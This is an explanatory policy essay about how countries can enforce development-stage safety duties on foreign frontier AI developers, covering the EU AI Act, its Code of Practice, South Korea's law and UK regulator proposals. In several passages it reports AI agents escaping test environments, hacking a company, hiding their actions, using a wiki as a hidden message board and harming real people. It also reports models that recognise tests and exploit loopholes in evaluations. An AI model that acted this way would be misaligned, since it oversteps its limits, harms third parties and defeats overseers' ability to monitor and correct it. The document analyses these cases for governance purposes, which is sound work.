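# How a country can enforce safety requirements on foreign developers of frontier AI

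## The problem of a developer in one country and users in another

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available at the time. It can write software, answer expert questions in science and, when connected to tools such as a web browser, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and people almost everywhere use them. Most governments concerned about the dangers are therefore concerned about models built by companies they did not license, on premises their inspectors cannot enter.

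The *developer* is the company that trains a model and decides on its release; EU law calls it the provider. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a model, or a product built on one, in its own work or services. The *home state* is the country where the developer is based, whose courts and officials can give it direct orders. A *host state* is a country where people use the model and whose regulator wants assurance about it. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer draw a similar distinction between developer states and deployer states in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*. They note that every developer state is also a deployer state, so an American regulator looking at a Chinese model is in the position of a host state's regulator.

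The United States produced 64.5% of the "notable" models of 2024 and China produced 24.2%, according to figures in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts. A model can count as notable just by gathering 1,000 citations, so the group is wider than the frontier. Hacker and colleagues write that the leading companies developing the most advanced systems have their headquarters in the United States, China, France and "very few other states".

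Countries differ in how much influence they have over the foreign companies whose AI their residents use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) observes that the UK lacks both the United States' direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A country that depends on a foreign developer also depends on that developer's government. In July 2026, British MPs warned that recent US restrictions had shown how a foreign power could cut UK scientists off from AI systems (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026).

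### From training to release

There is no agreed threshold for what counts as frontier AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written jointly by Chinese and foreign experts, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for computing power, on the ground that the boundary moves. An earlier, influential definition in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) covers highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The paper uses "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do.

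Legislators usually want measurable criteria. Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a developer can now stay under such a threshold and still reach frontier capability by having the model do more computing each time someone uses it. Whether the computing happens in training or in use, the developer holds most of the information that determines whether a model falls under a rule.

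Bengio and colleagues divide the making of a model into six stages, which in practice overlap:

1. Developers collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet.
2. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from that data.
3. In post-training, developers refine it with further examples and with rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones.
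4. They then combine the model with other parts, such as a chat window, web access and content filters, into a usable system. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system.
5. Deployment follows, inside the company, outside it or both.
6. Afterwards developers monitor the system and update it.

Becoming a frontier AI developer from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which partly explains why so few countries have one.

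The fifth stage includes a gap that matters a good deal to a host state. Developers use their most advanced models inside the company for weeks or months before any public release, a practice known as *internal deployment*. During that time, no foreign regulator has a product to inspect, and it may not know that the model exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyber attack, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

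Harm can happen in that period. *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK Parliament (Rough, 2026), describes how, in the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped the environment where the company was testing them, reached the internet, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. In a letter that September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), the committee's chair asked the UK's minister for AI for an update, although an American company had run the test on its own model.

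Government testers have had accidents too. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. Models can also be stolen before release, and Anderljung and colleagues note that the thief then has the model without waiting for any launch decision.

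### What only the developer can do

A hospital or bank that uses a model can limit what its staff ask of it, check the answers and switch it off. But it cannot remove instructions for making a pathogen from the training data. It also has no say in which behaviour the developer rewarded in post-training, how well the developer guards the model against theft, or what the developer let the model do on the company's own network before launch. A deployer can partly compensate for some of these choices, for instance by adding a filter, but it can no longer do anything about others by the time the model crosses a border.

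This is the root of the distinction between regulating development and regulating use. A rule on use might require a clinic to have a doctor confirm every diagnosis that an AI system suggests. A *development-stage duty* concerns how a company trains, tests, secures and approves a model, regardless of who later uses it or for what purpose.

Rules on use appeal to a host state because the people who must obey them live there. Hacker and colleagues argue that a state can penalise a local deployer without foreign help, and that deployers are too numerous to have the market power that has weakened enforcement against large technology companies. They also concede that deployers cannot reduce every risk. Anderljung and colleagues make this point most strongly. If a model has a dangerous ability that nobody noticed, supervising hospitals and power companies does little to prevent harm, because the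 person who exploits it may be a criminal whom no sector regulator supervises.

In 2022, a UK government paper proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Ritchie and colleagues describe how ChatGPT's release later that year raised doubts about whether this was enough. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but Rough reports that the government had introduced no such law by October 2026. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2026) repeated the government's view that, for nearly all AI systems, regulation should apply where people use them. "Nearly all" leaves room for exceptions, most obviously for frontier models.

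A host state could learn something by testing the finished model without examining the developer's process, but this approach has several limits. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. Testers also cannot try everything a general-purpose model might do. Moreover, a model's abilities can grow after the test. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of users who found that telling a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems. New tools or further training can have the same effect. Finally, a test of the finished model comes too late to prevent problems during the developer's internal use.

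A regulator therefore has reason to ask about things it can't learn from the finished model: what the developer tested for and when, what earlier versions did, who had access, who approved the release and on what evidence. The answers don't prove that the model is safe either. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence so far on how well developers' risk management works in practice, and a company could follow all its own procedures and still release something dangerous. Evidence about the process and tests of the model each fill some of the gaps the other leaves.

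### Four regulatory tasks

Suppose a developer abroad has finished a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer's *risk assessment* documents what harm the model could cause, how likely that harm is, and which safeguards reduce it. It states that filters stop nearly all requests for help with such weapons and that the remaining risk is small. A host state that wants to do more than file the document has four separate jobs.

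*Verification* means that somebody other than the developer checks that the assessment is true and complete. The checker must repeat some of the tests and find out whether the developer left out any that went badly. This requires access to the model, to records and probably to staff, all of which may be in another country.

Even when a risk is correctly assessed as "small", someone must decide whether it is small enough. This *acceptability decision* is a judgement about what a society will tolerate, which no measurement can settle. At present companies mostly make it themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices towards such weapons, and released the models after adding safeguards. Some companies count only the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, so each release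 can look modest while the total risk rises. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the decision "must ultimately rest with Government". Governments may well disagree, since a country with few laboratories and weak hospitals has more to fear from an outbreak than one that is better equipped.

If the answer is no, the state needs a *prevention power*, meaning a legal power to delay, restrict, withdraw or forbid a model before harm occurs, rather than fine the developer afterwards. The value of this power depends on when the state can use it, because an order that stops a public launch does not stop the developer from using the model internally.

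A country gives its law *extraterritorial reach* when it applies that law to conduct or companies outside its territory. Writing such a clause is much easier than getting a foreign company to obey it. Hacker and colleagues think only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", have the power to enforce their digital rules abroad.

A country can do one of these jobs well and still be unable to do the others. It may have skilled testers but no power to stop anything, or broad powers but nobody who can understand a risk assessment. Countries are unevenly prepared even without the added difficulty of a developer based abroad. The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably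 stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

### How a model reaches users abroad

Whom a host state can actually find depends on how the model arrives. There are four main supply routes.

| Supply route | Who runs the model | Whom the host state can usually find on its territory |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own online service | The developer, on computers that may all be abroad | Users and business customers; sometimes a local office or subsidiary of the developer |
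| A cloud reseller | A cloud company, in its data centres | The cloud company's local subsidiary or data centre, where it has one, and its customers |
| A product built on the model | The developer or a cloud company, out of sight behind the product | The maker of the product if it is local; otherwise the organisations that use the product |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Whoever runs a copy locally, if the state can identify them |

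The World Internet Conference proposes that responsibility should follow each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. This is awkward for a host state because the party with control is often not the party the state can reach. A developer has the most control over its own service, where it can watch for misuse, change the safeguards overnight or cut off a country. Yet it may have no one in the host state to receive a legal notice.

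If a local company sells a customer-service chatbot that runs on a foreign model, the regulator can visit the company, inspect the chatbot and order it off the market. But the company may know almost nothing about how the developer trained the model.

Cloud resellers are an intermediate case. Ansari reviews proposals to make computing providers keep records, verify customers and enforce rules on a government's behalf, and argues that this approach can apply to the everyday use of models as well as their training. A cloud company with a data centre in the host state is a large, visible business that can switch a model off for its customers. But because it did not build the model, it would have to ask the developer for the risk assessment.

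An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are available for anyone to download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies, and people who have them can remove the safeguards. This route matters more because such models are close to the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at about four to eight months in its first trends report, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

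A single model can travel by several of these routes at once, so a state that closes one may find its users on another.

### Four positions

Governments can take four broad approaches. The first is conditional market access, of which the EU AI Act is the main example. A developer anywhere in the world must meet duties on how it builds a model before the model may enter the host's market. The second is to give a national regulator the legal power to examine models and to refuse or stop them, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee urged for the UK in November 2026. The third is to rely on the developer's home government, which can give it direct orders, and to tie countries together through shared standards and *mutual recognition*, in which one regulator accepts another's checks in place of its own. The fourth combines testing that developers agree to with binding rules for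 domestic users, and is closest to current British practice. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers, though it warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

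## The case for making safe development a condition of market access

Governments already set conditions on how foreign companies make their goods. An Indian factory that makes medicines for sale in Germany must meet manufacturing standards at least equivalent to the EU's own. Supporters of conditional market access want a similar rule for frontier AI. A developer could train a model anywhere, but could offer it to people in the host state only after testing, securing and documenting it as that state's law requires.

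One reason to make safe development a condition of market access is that it treats domestic and foreign developers equally. Mistral, a French developer, must follow EU law. If that law applied only to companies based in the EU, Mistral would have to pay for evaluations and security that an American rival could skip while selling to the same customers. Mistral would have a reason to move abroad, and the American model would be no safer for European users. A rule that binds both companies is also easier to defend against the charge that the EU is protecting its own industry.

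Supporters also want the duty to fall on a company that can carry it out. Deployers cannot redo or correct the developer's work, so a law that regulated only deployers would either require them to vouch for work they can't see or leave that work unregulated. The developer has the records, the engineers and the model, and it earns money from the market whose rules it has to meet.

Finally, a large market gives companies a reason to comply. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when companies find it easier to follow one strict standard everywhere. The law firm Slaughter and May asks whether the AI Act will have this effect. There is particular reason to expect it for development-stage duties, because a company can easily give each country a different content filter but is unlikely to pay for a separate European training run. If it tests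 a model more carefully to sell it in the EU, users in Brazil benefit too. This assumes that the company wants the market enough to comply, instead of releasing the model there late or not at all.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, for instance through an online interface, a download, a cloud service or an application.

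A local company that adapts a foreign model rarely takes over the developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does so only if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that would mean more than 10²⁵ further operations, which few local companies could afford. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

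The Act imposes basic duties on providers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones on providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. It can contest the presumption in that notice by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission disagrees, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A European Commission Q&A lists criteria such as the model's evaluated capabilities, its number of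 users and the tools it can use. This power partly answers Ansari's point that developers can now reach frontier capability with less training, although the Commission must first learn enough about the model to designate it.

| When | What the developer must do | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Once it knows that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Systemic risk |
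| Before release in the EU | Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | All, except some open-source models without systemic risk |
| From release in the EU | Keep technical documentation, including details of the training process, and inform companies that build on the model | All, with the same exception |
| From release in the EU | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | All |
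| Throughout the model's life | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model and the hardware it runs on | Systemic risk |
| After a serious incident | Report it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay" | Systemic risk |

Article 53 contains the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. Article 55 adds duties on evaluation, risk, security and incidents for systemic-risk models. Article 55 imposes duties at the development stage because it requires developers to deal with risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. However, the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

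The *authorised representative* is a contact whom the Commission can address instead of the developer. Friedl (2025) points out that the EU already requires foreign businesses to have such representatives under its laws on data protection, online services and medical devices. Under Article 54, the representative must check that the developer has drawn up the documentation and met its other duties. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, answer the AI Office's requests and cooperate with any action the office takes.

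If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. That could serve as an early warning, but the representative has little independence because the developer chooses it and decides how much it sees. Article 54 also does not make the representative liable for the developer's breaches, whereas EU law on medical devices can make a foreign manufacturer's representative jointly liable for a defective device.

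### A worked fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the safety duties, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or disobeys an order. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American developer with a turnover of €20 billion that failed to assess a serious risk could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

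Above that point, the maximum fine equals about eleven days of turnover, or less for a company that is growing quickly. If the American developer doubles its turnover to €40 billion this year, the same €600 million equals about five and a half days of current sales. The Commission must also keep the fine proportionate to the breach, and the Court of Justice can reduce, increase or cancel it. A company might reasonably worry more about an order under Article 93 to restrict or withdraw its model.

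### The Code of Practice

The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks leaves much unspecified. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers more detailed instructions. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to developers of systemic-risk models.

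The Code is voluntary, but it has legal consequences. Under Article 55, a developer can rely on an approved code to show that it meets its duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A developer that followed such a standard would be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Code gives signatories an agreed way to show compliance but no such presumption, and the Commission can still find that a signatory broke the Act. When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must take into account the commitments a company made under the Code.

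The safety chapter consists of ten commitments, built around two documents. The first is a *framework*, in which the company sets out how it manages systemic risk across all its models. The second is a *model report*, which the company writes about a particular model and normally gives to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. Between the two comes a sequence of work. The developer identifies the risks of the model and analyses how likely and severe they are, partly with the help of outside evaluators. It then decides whether they are acceptable under criteria it has set in its framework, and adds safeguards against misuse and theft. Every signatory has to consider four kinds of risk:

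- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The remaining commitments concern responsibility within the company, incidents and records. They make some of the Act's vague phrases more precise. For example, they turn "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first incident report. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to five for a serious cybersecurity breach, to fifteen for some other harms.

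The list of the Code's signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. The Commission later said, in explaining its enforcement powers, that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models had signed.

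A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all the duties in the Act. It must show that it meets them by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. Until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice as acting in good faith. Signing therefore saves a company some argument and uncertainty, which may be enough to attract developers that intend to comply anyway, but it gives much less to a developer that intends to ignore the Act.

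### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time matters more for older models that people still use than for frontier models, which companies replace within months. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, advises companies to determine which of their models qualify.

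The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July, did not change this timetable. According to WSGR Data Advisor, it postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those put to certain sensitive uses or built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. Many European organisations that build or use high-risk systems therefore have more time, while the foreign developers whose models they rely on must comply now.

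The AI Office prefers to start by talking with developers and to use its formal powers only when talking is not enough. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials question developers about how they assess and reduce risks, as "a first tool of choice". It had held such talks during the year before enforcement began and expected to continue or intensify them afterwards. This approach suits an authority with limited staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to its statement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and it has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI companies. Whistleblowers could be especially useful when a company's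 offices are on another continent.

Events soon tested the preference for dialogue. On 31 July, two days before the new powers began, Commission officials told Reuters that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent hacking incidents involving the companies' models (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which acts as a representative for such developers, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative.

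Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered how developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model after release. Other questions concerned copyright. Some developers received no request at that stage because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

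AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes these requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. A company still risks a fine if it persistently fails to answer or gives misleading information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats such requests as the foundation of the system, because without them the AI Office cannot tell whether developers are meeting their duties.

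In September the Commission became more threatening. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a timeline. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted a report on the incident. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day, a Commission spokesman told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

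The law led OpenAI to report the incident to a European authority, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported in time. The Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, and Cornelißen cites press reports that OpenAI's leadership had known about the matter for weeks before confirming it publicly.

The Commission eventually used its formal powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of the incidents. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent them requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, the office had found the documents they provided voluntarily to be insufficient. Accounts of the period up to early December describe talks, questions and tests, but no fine and no order to change or withdraw a model.

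Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so the lack of penalties does not show that the law is weak. Modest evidence suggests that the law helps the EU get information. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to let the EU examine its Mythos model, after months of requests and shortly before the Commission could have demanded access. The approaching deadline may have influenced Anthropic, though the timing alone cannot prove that. The public record of these months contains almost nothing that would establish whether the Act has led developers to make their models safer.

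### South Korea's smaller penalties

A similar law in South Korea, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Developers of the most computationally demanding systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report the results to the government. The threshold for these duties is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, so they cover fewer models.

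Foreign AI companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea. A company is large enough if, for example, its total annual sales exceed 1 trillion won or an average of more than a million people in Korea use its service each day. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative, or for disobeying an order to correct a breach, is 30 million won (less than €20,000), and the government announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

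Such a fine would be negligible for a company with €20 billion in sales. South Korea must therefore rely on other motives, such as a company's wish to protect its reputation and keep its access to Korean customers. Another country could copy the text of the EU's rules and still have the same problem, because their deterrent effect depends on the size of the penalty and the value of the market.

### Does product law fit a training process?

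Critics object that the EU has applied rules designed for products to an activity that creates risks long before there is a product. An ordinary appliance enters the market on a specific date, and an inspector who buys one in a shop gets the same appliance as everyone else. A frontier model can attack other computers or help build its successor while its developer is still using it only internally.

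The text of the Act gives this objection some support. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that companies use for research or prototyping before release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. This became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when agents escaped from tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that breaks out of its testing environment, and legal experts disagree.

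There is a reasonable case that the EU AI Act applies to a model before its release. Article 55 covers risks that "stem from the development" of a model, which would make little sense if everything before release were irrelevant. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise during training, when the developer first knows that the model will pass the threshold. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the Act, but makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions. This exception gives the argument limited support, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, and an escape is an accident.

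Internal use raises a similar difficulty. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into one of its own systems. Models used purely for internal processes that affect neither other people's rights nor a service to customers are exempt, except for models with systemic risk. But this passage concerns systems that the developer has put on the market or into service, so it is much harder to apply to a model that researchers in California use among themselves and never offer to anyone in Europe.

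The objection is weaker once a developer sells the model in the EU, because the Commission can then ask how the company trained and tested it, much as a medicines inspector can ask about a batch made months earlier. A company that plans to sell in the EU must therefore keep proper records and carry out its evaluations before it has a model to sell. The Act also requires developers to keep their documentation up to date and to continue managing risks, so it matters little that models change after release.

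The main gap is in models that a developer has not yet released in the EU, or never will. The EU cannot put pressure on a company by refusing it permission to sell a model it does not intend to sell. Legislators could close part of this gap by making market access depend on the company's conduct as a whole. A developer that wanted to sell any model in the EU would then have to manage the risks of its unreleased models too. This would fit the way frontier companies work much better than rules for individual models. But European officials would be supervising research in another country, on models that Europeans might never use. The developer's home government would be far more likely to resist that than a rule about products sold in Europe.

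## The case for a national regulator that can refuse or stop a model

The EU AI Act lets a developer release a model without asking permission and leaves the Commission to investigate afterwards. A stricter approach is to give a national regulator the right to see a developer's safety evidence before release, and the power to refuse or stop the model if the evidence is not good enough. The UK is a good place to examine this idea because it already has much of the expertise such a regulator would need. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has an international reputation for testing frontier models, but it depends on developers' goodwill.

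Suppose AISI finds that a new American model will help with a biological weapon if the user rewords the request. AISI can tell the developer and warn ministers, but it has no power to stop the release if the developer disagrees. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the company's safety assessment differs from the public one.

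In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the policy researcher Oliver Ritchie gives two examples of decisions in which Britain had no formal say. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and chose which businesses would get it early. AISI examined the model's abilities, but the British government could not have changed the plan. Anthropic later released another model, Fable, and the US government then blocked non-Americans from using it. A British regulator might have set conditions on who in Britain could use Mythos, but it could not have made the US government restore access to Fable, because the power to refuse a model does not give a country access to one.

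### The committee's ten gaps

The committee, whose members come from three parties, identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The table groups them by what the state lacks.

| What the state lacks | Gaps, with the committee's numbering |
|---|---|
| A standard for judging models | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds (I) |
| Reliable information | Legal powers to get access to models (II); independent verification of safety claims (III); evidence of safety before release (V); mandatory incident reporting (VI); protection for whistleblowers (X) |
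| Power to prevent harm | Controls on internal deployment, training and containment (IV); power to restrict or halt deployment (VII); stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be undone (VIII) |
| Remedies afterwards | Liability and redress (IX) |

Half of the gaps concern information, and a power to stop models is of little use without it. Gap IV is the most ambitious to close because it covers training and internal use, where it is doubtful that the EU's law applies.

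None of the ten headings concerns the reach of British law, yet the committee acknowledges that firms outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Some gaps are therefore much easier for Parliament to close than others. Parliament could require evidence of safety before a company sells a model in Britain, because British courts can enforce a ban on sales there. It could protect whistleblowers at Google DeepMind in London, but would struggle to protect an engineer in San Francisco from an American employer. It has least control over training abroad. Open-weight models, which the committee notes Chinese developers increasingly produce, are also difficult to control because a British order would have to reach the developer before it published the weights.

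The committee does not think that a regulator alone would be enough. It suggests that the UK may need five approaches together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

A general duty to prevent harm would make developers responsible for looking for risks that no rule mentions, whereas an ordinary safety rule specifies what to test for a known risk. British employers have been under a duty of this kind since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires them to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". Such a duty suits frontier AI because models' new abilities often surprise even their developers. But someone still has to decide how much prevention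 is enough. Unless the risk thresholds missing under gap I are set, the regulator and the developer could end up arguing about this from scratch for every model.

### Enforcing promises that companies have already made

Ritchie argues for regulating models directly partly because it is more efficient. If the government wants models to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), it can ask the few frontier developers once, rather than asking thousands of businesses that build on their models and are less able to comply. Ritchie compares this with road safety, where some rules govern how people drive and others require manufacturers to fit seatbelts. On this view, a new regulator could reduce the total burden of regulation.

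He proposes enforcing the commitments that most frontier AI companies made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies agreed to identify and manage serious risks, test models before release and tell governments how they had done so. This is a clever place to start, because a company can't easily call a duty unworkable after publicly promising to fulfil it. However, the Seoul commitments let companies set their own risk thresholds, so a regulator that enforced them as written couldn't punish a company for promising too little.

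Ritchie also answers the objection that banning a model in Britain would not stop a virus designed with it abroad, and that Britain would be better off with the model because it might help find a cure. He sees some merit in this but thinks it applies only to the most severe international risks. If the problem is that a chatbot will talk to children about sex, Britain can keep it out whatever other countries do. And access to the model may not help much where attack is much easier than defence, as he believes it is with engineered viruses.

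This defence works best for local harms. For pandemics, it shows that unrestricted access may be less valuable than it seems, but it does not show that a British ban would protect anyone. Ritchie also argues that a country with its own rules has more to offer in international negotiations and better evidence of what works.

### Principles or licences?

Proposals for a British regulator differ in how much they would specify in advance. Ritchie and colleagues propose a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. Such a regulator might require that a model give novices no serious help with weapons and leave the developer to show how it meets that standard. It can respond to new techniques without waiting for Parliament. But a broad principle leaves a well-funded company plenty of room to argue, so the regulator needs staff who can tell a good safety argument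 from a bad one.

In July 2026, MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reported the group's more detailed proposal for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm. The power to set conditions would give the regulator an option between approval and a ban. It could, for instance, let hospitals use a model while the developer fixed a weakness that made it unsafe for the general public.

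The campaign group ControlAI would start from a prohibition. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out three kinds of licence:

- A training licence would be necessary for any model whose training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as the EU's threshold. The developer would have to submit plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut the system down.
- A compute licence would cover cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
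- An application licence would cover companies that build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable.

The compute licence would apply to many organisations besides frontier AI developers. A data centre running at exactly 10¹⁷ operations per second would need 10⁸ seconds (10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷), or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. About a hundred high-end AI chips from 2023 have that capacity, so the rule could apply to a university's computing cluster. A low threshold would make it harder for a developer to hide a large training run by splitting it between sites, but the regulator would spend much of its time on organisations that pose little danger.

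ControlAI would also prohibit models of any size from exceeding human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environments or improving other AI systems. Read literally, the last prohibition would ban the common practice of using existing models to write code and training data for new ones. A new AI Security Board would set the main thresholds and could order a shutdown.

It is unclear how a training licence would apply to a developer abroad. The UK cannot license a training run in Texas, but it could forbid British companies to build on a model whose developer had no British licence. For a foreign developer, the licence would then be a condition of selling in Britain, much like the EU's rules but with approval in advance. The group's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has a similar limitation. One of its stated purposes is to prevent the development of superintelligence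 "within the United Kingdom", although the companies most likely to build it are elsewhere.

### How the promise of a law lapsed

Both main parties once accepted that voluntary measures might not be enough. In February 2024, the Conservative government said it would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful systems. According to Computer Weekly, it said voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced capabilities. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then asked which criteria, such as a model's performance or the computing power used in training, would trigger a decision to legislate.

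The committee also found that the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that this broke an agreement made at the international summit in Britain in November 2023. The MPs wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused.

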